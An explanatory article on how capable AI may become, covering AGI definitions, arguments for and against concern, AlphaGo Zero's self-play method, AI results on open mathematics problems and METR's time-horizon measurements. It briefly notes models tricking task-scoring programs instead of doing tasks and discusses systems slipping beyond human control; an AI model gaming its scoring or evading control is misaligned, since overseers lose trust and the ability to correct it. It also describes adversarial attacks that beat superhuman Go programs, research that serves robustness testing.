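# Does rapid AI progress give reason to worry about how capable AI can become?

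## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that people do by thinking. Most current AI systems learn a task from examples or practice instead of following steps written by a programmer. On some tasks, machines that learn this way now outperform every human expert. The best-known case is the board game Go, where DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human professionals by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Recent systems have also produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

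The question is how capable AI systems can become and whether that should worry anyone. Conn (2017) raised it in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, an article about a principle that warns against strong assumptions about upper limits to AI, and used Go as an example. By November 2026 the question had become a matter of company policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the ChatGPT developer, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they left open what the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, and what would happen if a developer broke it.

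### Four questions in one

People who ask how worried to be about AI's progress usually run four questions together.

1. How fast is capability rising? Capability means what a system can do, measured by its success on stated tasks. It says nothing about what the system is inclined to do.
2. How high can capability go? A ceiling is a level that progress cannot pass, whether the task, physics or a particular method sets it.
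3. How well do people understand the rise? A developer who can say in advance what the next system will do is better placed than one who finds out afterwards.
4. How much of the rise is dangerous? Some abilities give a system, or the person using it, the means to do serious harm. Many do not.

A flooded cellar shows that how fast water rises, where it will stop and how much damage it will do are separate questions. Suppose water has been coming in since a storm and has risen ten centimetres in the past hour. The owner cannot tell from that figure where it will stop. If it seeps in from the ground, it will settle at the level of the groundwater outside, which could be twenty centimetres or two metres above the floor. The owner cannot judge the damage from the height of the room either. If the fuse box is at knee height, trouble starts while the water is still far from the ceiling, whereas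 water could fill an empty cellar and ruin almost nothing. An owner who knows where the water comes from can predict more than one who only measures its level.

A Go program far above every human player threatens nobody, however much better it could still become. But an AI system with certain other abilities could do harm long before it came near any limit on its capability. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, named persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as such abilities. He thought them especially important in a system that might not reliably follow human intentions.

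The question of how capable AI can become has several readings, depending on which limit is meant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself, of silicon chips, and of neural networks as a kind of algorithm, as well as an earlier stall that weaknesses in the starting AI might cause. Someone who predicts that language models will stop improving and someone who denies that machines must stop near the human level may therefore both be right, because they are talking about different limits.

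### What the systems are

Nearly all the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation done in layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. Training sets the weights. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the desired one and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. Nobody specifies which features the network should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

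A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. This training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which gives each output a score, or reward, and makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. They call the reward verifiable when a program can check it exactly, as with a won game, a passed software test or a valid proof. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the later techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one large predictor. He calls that process simpler and "less interpretable" than a set of techniques aimed at specific capabilities.

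An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next one. It works with much less human oversight than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Benchmarks supply much of the evidence about capability, but they can mislead, because a model may have seen the questions during training and because test items leave out many of the complications of real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting difference between test results and practical performance the "evaluation gap". It also describes capabilities as "jagged", since the same system can excel on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026)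 recounts a deeper objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Two terms mark levels of AI capability, and people dispute how to define both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most mental tasks, rather than mastering a single one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition, which sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides the total score equally among ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and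 GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, so different weights could have put it much nearer to AGI or much further from it.

Genewein and colleagues choose a lower bar, roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. An earlier Google DeepMind framework uses several levels instead of a single bar, and rates depth and breadth of performance separately. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the framework places frontier language models, the most capable ones, at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserves the usual sense of AGI for a higher level, "Competent AGI". The same paper describes a 2023 dispute over one research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed on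 what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

People still disagree about whether AGI already exists. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, is among those who suggest that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI; *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites her comparison of how well Anthropic's model Claude and the company's top engineers write code. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that present systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Part of the difficulty is deciding which humans to compare AI with. People differ widely in schooling, culture and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. The human standard also changes as better tools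 make people more capable.

Superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to the wording of a petition against its development, quoted by CBS News, and to the definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *AI as IA* (2025). The definition excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go, though some speakers apply the word to single fields. Turner, for example, calls current models "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics. The definition also leaves open whether the system must outperform each human separately or a whole research field, which is much harder. Genewein and colleagues take the stricter reading. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only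 the technology of 2010, since otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence first and use it to solve the problem.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, so "smarter than us" has no clear meaning. This objection counts against any single score, including the percentages above. It counts less against questions about capability, because these can address one task at a time. We can ask how far the best human performance on a task falls short of the best possible performance, a distance known as headroom, without taking a view on what intelligence is.

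### The case for concern

The argument that rapid progress is a reason to worry rests on four premises.

1. Humans are not near the ceiling. On many tasks there is no reason to think that the best human performance is the best possible. A program can run faster on better hardware, exist in many exact copies and share with all of them what one has learned. Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many copies work together.
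2. Present methods can pass humans. They have done so in Go, and now in parts of mathematics and computer security, which nobody can dismiss as games. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, argues that what still separates models from greatly surpassing people in every field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports. Wang has a commercial interest in that view, but the view itself is testable.
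3. The rise may be quick. This claims a real possibility and no more. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), in spending on hardware (2.5 times) and in the efficiency of algorithms (3 times), and round the product down to about tenfold a year. How much capability each tenfold step buys is uncertain. AI that does AI research could speed the process further.
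4. Danger comes with it. The skill that finds a security flaw in order to repair it also finds one to exploit, so a more capable system gives more means to whoever directs it. If nobody directs it, everything depends on its goals. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the hidden assumption explicit: superintelligence must not imply benevolence. A Kantian tradition in ethics denies this, and expects more rational beings to understand morality better and act on it. Altman and Brockman see a risk even if the goals are good. A perfectly aligned system, one that pursues what its developers intended, could still slip beyond human control, in the summary of their post in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

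### The case for calm

Four premises support the opposite conclusion. The numbering runs on, so that each premise has its own number.

5. The successes are on checkable tasks. Go has a winner, a formal proof is valid or invalid, and code passes its tests or fails them. Training by verifiable reward needs such a check, and most human work offers none: no program can score a school reform or a diplomatic compromise within seconds. If the method depends on the check, a string of victories in mathematics predicts little about the rest.
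6. Growth meets limits. Chips, electricity, money and training data are all finite. In finite systems fast growth typically bends into an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top, and from the steep part nobody can read off where the flat part begins. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, grant that current methods may run into their natural limits by the end of the decade.
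7. Developers understand the methods. People write the training program, choose the data and decide how much computing power to spend, and they can copy, pause or inspect the finished system down to its last number. No earlier technology with a claim to intelligence was so open to study. A developer who sees the next step coming can decline to take it.
8. Capability is not power. A high score brings no money, legal authority, factories or hands. Laws and institutions stand in between, as does the slow pace at which organisations change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". On that view, as Genewein and colleagues summarise it, its effects may be profound but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

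The urgent form of the argument for concern needs all four of its premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. That is too low to predict that the danger will occur but still high for a serious danger, so a person can moderately doubt every premise and still have reason to worry. Premise 3 plays a different role from the others, since a slow rise to a dangerous level would still be dangerous but would leave more time to prepare.

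A single premise can justify calm if it is strong enough and relevant. Limits to growth are reassuring only if they take hold before AI reaches the level at which harm begins. Knowing how a system is trained helps only to the extent that it shows what the next system can do, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* describes developers who often learn this only after they have built it. The gap between capability and power is smaller when a person with bad intentions supplies the missing power. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn that he worried far more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill than about a system deciding to do so by itself. Even if premise 5 is entirely true, it leaves reason to worry about hacking, because breaking into a computer is a checkable task.

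## How learning systems came to surpass human experts

A machine that only imitates experts has no obvious way to surpass them. If it is trained to predict an expert's next move, it scores best by choosing the move the expert would make, even when that move is a mistake. DeepMind's Go programs overcame this limit by learning from their own games, and DeepMind published the method in enough detail to follow step by step.

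In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board and capturing the other's stones by surrounding them. There are far too many possible games to check them all, so a strong player needs both a feel for good moves and the ability to read ahead. The first AlphaGo learned to recognize good moves from records of human games, then refined this ability by playing against itself. In March 2016, a version known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the design and training of its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

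### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it, and gives two outputs. One is a list of 362 probabilities, p, with an entry for each point on the board and one for passing. The other is a number between −1 and +1, the value v, which estimates whether the player to move will lose or win. The weights are random at the start, so both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats a loop:

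1. The program searches. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position that the program has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program works the result into the running average of every move that led there.
2. The program picks a move. It counts how often the simulations tried each option and turns the counts into probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game it draws at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the option with the most visits.
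3. The game ends and the rules settle who won. Every position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. The training program adjusts the weights, using positions from the last 500,000 games, so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and produces the next batch of games.

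In the search, each simulation chooses at every position s the move a with the largest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move. U is a bonus that steers the search towards promising moves it has neglected:

U(s, a) = k × P(s, a) × √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P(s, a) is the probability the network assigned to the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The search tries moves that the network rates highly early on. Each visit shrinks a move's bonus, so the search keeps returning to it only if the results are good. If the network has overrated the move, the simulations find the refutation a few moves later, the average drops, and the search tries other moves instead.

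The search therefore usually finds a better move than the network's initial prediction. Training then adjusts the network to predict, without searching, the move that the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from this improved prediction.

The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the winner. The expression πᵀ log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's probability; the raised T is vector notation for this sum. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the minus sign makes the term positive, and it is smallest when p equals π. In the term c‖θ‖², θ is the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 0.0001. This term discourages extreme weights, which tend to fit the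 training games too closely and new games badly.

Suppose a position allows only two moves. The network assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30% and values the position at 0.1. The search assigns them 20% and 80%, and the player goes on to win, which counts as 1. The value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and the move term, with natural logarithms, is −(0.2 × log 0.7 + 0.8 × log 0.3) = 1.03. If training shifts the network's probabilities to 20% and 80% and its value to 0.6, the terms fall to 0.16 and 0.50, without a person having to say which move was good.

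### How strong it became

DeepMind ran the training twice. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with the program spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. The resulting program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match. The second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. That program won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Master used the same learning algorithm, but it had started from human games and relied on features that engineers had designed by hand.

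The figure of three days is slightly misleading, because training must have used many machines at once. AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, playing its 4.9 million training games one after another would have taken about 12 years. The program also needed far more practice than people do. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish 182,500, less than 4% of that total.

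To compare the programs, Silver and colleagues used Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76%.

| Program | Elo rating | Source of its skill |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 5,185 | its own games |
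| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | human games, then its own |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | human games, then its own |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | human games, then its own |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | its own games |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating is 327 points higher than Master's, which implies about 6.6 wins for every loss (10^(327/400)), or an 87% win rate. AlphaGo Zero won 89% of the games in their actual match, which allowed much more thinking time per move. Its lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,446 points, which implies odds of roughly 4,100 to 1. That figure is only a rough guide, because a match at such odds would almost never include a loss to measure.

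Without search, which lets it look ahead during the game, AlphaGo Zero's network rates slightly below the 2015 program. Search adds more than 2,000 points. DeepMind also tested a newer arrangement of the network's layers and the merging of two separate networks into one. Each change added about 600 points, enough to make the improved version about a 32-to-1 favorite over the version without it. DeepMind (2017) attributed the programs' growing efficiency first to hardware and more recently to algorithms.

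AlphaZero soon showed that the method also worked in other games besides Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Chess was a demanding test because human experts had spent decades refining the best chess programs by hand. Silver (2018) compared AlphaZero with two champion programs, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi it won about 91% of its games against Elmo. The many draws in chess may mean that the best programs have little room to improve, but a match between two imperfect players cannot show how far either is from perfect play.

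### Why it could pass its teachers

DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games alone. This network matched experts more closely, predicting 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but it was the weaker player. The self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The human games came from amateurs on an online server, so a network trained on professional games might have done better. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on the result, concluded more generally that reinforcement learning can far outperform reliance on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

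Several features of Go helped. Its rules are exact, so a computer can work out what position follows from any move. Practice takes only computing time, and a lost game harms nobody. The result is unambiguous, so there is no judge for the program to flatter or mislead. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, whereas a beginner who faced only champions would lose every game and learn little. And since no training data came from people, the program was not limited to examples of human-level play.

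AlphaGo Zero learned largely without human knowledge, but DeepMind gave it the rules, a scoring method, a network suited to a square grid, and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equally good. Engineers based the network's design on work in image recognition and used an optimisation program to tune the search settings. From this starting point, the program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, which are long chases across the board, only late in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

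### Blind spots and borrowed ideas

A program that trains by playing against itself learns to fix only the weaknesses that its own play exploits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for remaining weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available program that builds on AlphaGo Zero's method and plays better than any human. They froze KataGo's weights and trained a second program purely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and took less than 14% as much computing power to train.

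The attacker did not play Go well, but it drew KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The trick also worked on other strong programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

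KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91% of games against the version with the developer's defence. Most of the new attacks were still forms of encirclement.

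So a program can beat every professional who plays ordinary Go and still lose to an amateur who knows the right strategy. This offers some comfort about powerful AI, since people might find a similar weakness in a system they needed to stop, though they would have to find it in time. Attackers could also exploit such a weakness if an organisation relied on the system for something important.

Human experts have also learned from these programs. Mok Jin-seok, who directs South Korea's national Go team, said in 2017 that players were already imitating earlier versions of AlphaGo, whose style had at first struck him as almost alien. In a 2023 chess study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues deliberately tried to teach experts a program's ideas. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that corresponded to strategic ideas, then kept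 the ideas that were unusual in human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then all did better on new positions. The sample was small and practice may account for part of the gain, but the result suggests that experts can learn at least some of the knowledge that puts a machine ahead of them.

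### From games to language models

Most work lacks the conditions that made Go suitable for learning systems. A self-driving system cannot learn by crashing a million times on real roads, and a traffic simulator is only as good as its model of other drivers. A medical treatment may take years to show its effect, and every trial involves patients.

Some work on computers is much closer to Go, because a computer can run a piece of code thousands of times and check the output against tests, although the tests may miss faults. Mathematical proof is closer still, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, without relying on anyone's opinion. But mathematics has no opponent. A Go system that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent each time it improves, whereas someone or something has to supply mathematical problems of suitable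 difficulty.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies much of the method used for Go to language models. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the kind of reasoning found in the successful attempts more likely. Models also do better when they have more time to think before answering. The OpenAI team behind a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours had brought surprising gains. This extra thinking serves roughly the same purpose as search in AlphaGo Zero.

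The method can reinforce only what the model sometimes gets right. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it succeeds once in a thousand, the chance of any success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%, and the rest of the time there is nothing to reward. A language model therefore depends heavily on the ability it starts with, which comes from human writing. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because a game between two players moving at random still has a winner, whereas random text almost never contains a proof.

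A model that depends on human text is not necessarily limited to the human level, because training with reward can take it beyond its examples. But this training requires a way to judge the model's answers, and the OpenAI team said that the tasks that matter for artificial general intelligence "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". Present methods may stall on tasks that lack such a check.

### Open problems in mathematics

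An unsolved problem is a good test of whether a model can surpass experts, because the model has no known solution to copy. Much of the attention has gone to the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of them.

The first big claim came in 2025, when an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's correction that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and found published solutions that he had missed.

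Real solutions followed within a year. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems that leading experts had set as a challenge. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that by July models had made significant contributions on their own. It gave the example of the unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

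In August OpenAI announced ten more results from its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated that the model had generated the mathematical arguments and that staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". But experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent human papers without proper credit. OpenAI had said at first that there had been no progress on these problems for at least a decade.

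Company announcements are a poor guide to how often a model succeeds, since companies choose what to announce. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed its list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and within a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented the benchmark as a way to bring rigour to a measure people had used informally.

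Two out of 68 is a low score, but nobody who had tried these problems before had solved any of them. People have since solved 17 of the 68, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI (2026). Copying cannot explain the models' scores, because every model tested up to late October had a knowledge cutoff that predated all the solutions.

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. The release therefore gives only a rough idea of the success rate. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew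 Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Experts had not checked the whole collection, so the small number of withdrawals does not show that the remaining papers are correct. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the papers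 to turn out correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had no Lean version.

Many of the papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A proof that nobody understands can still be correct, but it gives other mathematicians little to build on.

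Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the announced result, because Lean only confirms that the statement follows from its assumptions. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still believed that the Lean code contained a valid solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs.

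The most thorough outside check so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe fundamental forces. A famous prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part, and five outside physicists examined the claim. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a little too weak to establish the claim. The five physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rested. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand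 the 1,147-page written version.

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, disputes that the proof delivers what OpenAI announced. It points out that the official description of the prize problem rules out this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. OpenAI also claimed in October to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science*, noted that the paper and the Lean proof were public and that independent examination was still under way.

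It is hard to say how much of this comes from better ideas and how much from sustained work. The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He guessed that the mass gap, where no such groundwork exists, was still "pretty far off". Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the proof shows language models can carry out long and difficult arguments when someone has fixed the target and written down the criteria. He considers choosing the right physical principles a different task.

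On this reading, AI has surpassed experts at some of the hardest work in mathematics, but people still decide what is worth proving and recognise why a proof matters. An episode from December fits this view. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's published proofs also settled a question about the limits of computation that was harder than the one the model had been working on.

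The October papers may not fit it so well. According to Infobae, some of the questions they answer are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them. They suspect the model posed the problems itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, mathematics may be gaining a supply of new practice problems that does not depend on people, as Go had from the start.

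## How fast capability is rising and what the trend can show

A list of solved problems shows that AI has passed experts in at least one area, but not how fast it is improving, because nobody knows how much harder one open problem is than another. Benchmark scores can be compared from year to year, but usually not for long. Models soon answer nearly every question, researchers write a harder test, and the new scores don't continue the old trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who saw speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed those of 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

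In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, put easy and hard tests on a common scale by timing how long people take to complete each task. On METR's chart, the length of task that AI can complete grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development. Because of this influence, it matters how well the chart measures what people take it to measure.

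### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The procedure has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
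2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less than usual. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's value.
3. The model attempts each task several times: about eight in the first version, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and six now. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.
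4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve in step 4 has this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The number α measures the model's general strength on these tasks, and β measures how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. The term log₂ t rises by one each time the task doubles in length.

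Suppose α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes. A 50% chance of success means odds of 1, whose natural logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7 and the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4, whose natural logarithm is 1.386, so log₂ t = (4.2 − 1.386) / 0.6 = 4.69 and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the same model's horizon from about two hours to about half an hour.

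The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks that it completes. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the test. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

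### The series and its doubling times

The horizon has grown from seconds to most of two working days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values for the first five models below, and METR added the last in May 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
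| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. That is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. METR and others have published several doubling times, which differ mainly in the period they cover.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
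|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 revision, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 revision, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 revision, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times |

One later estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

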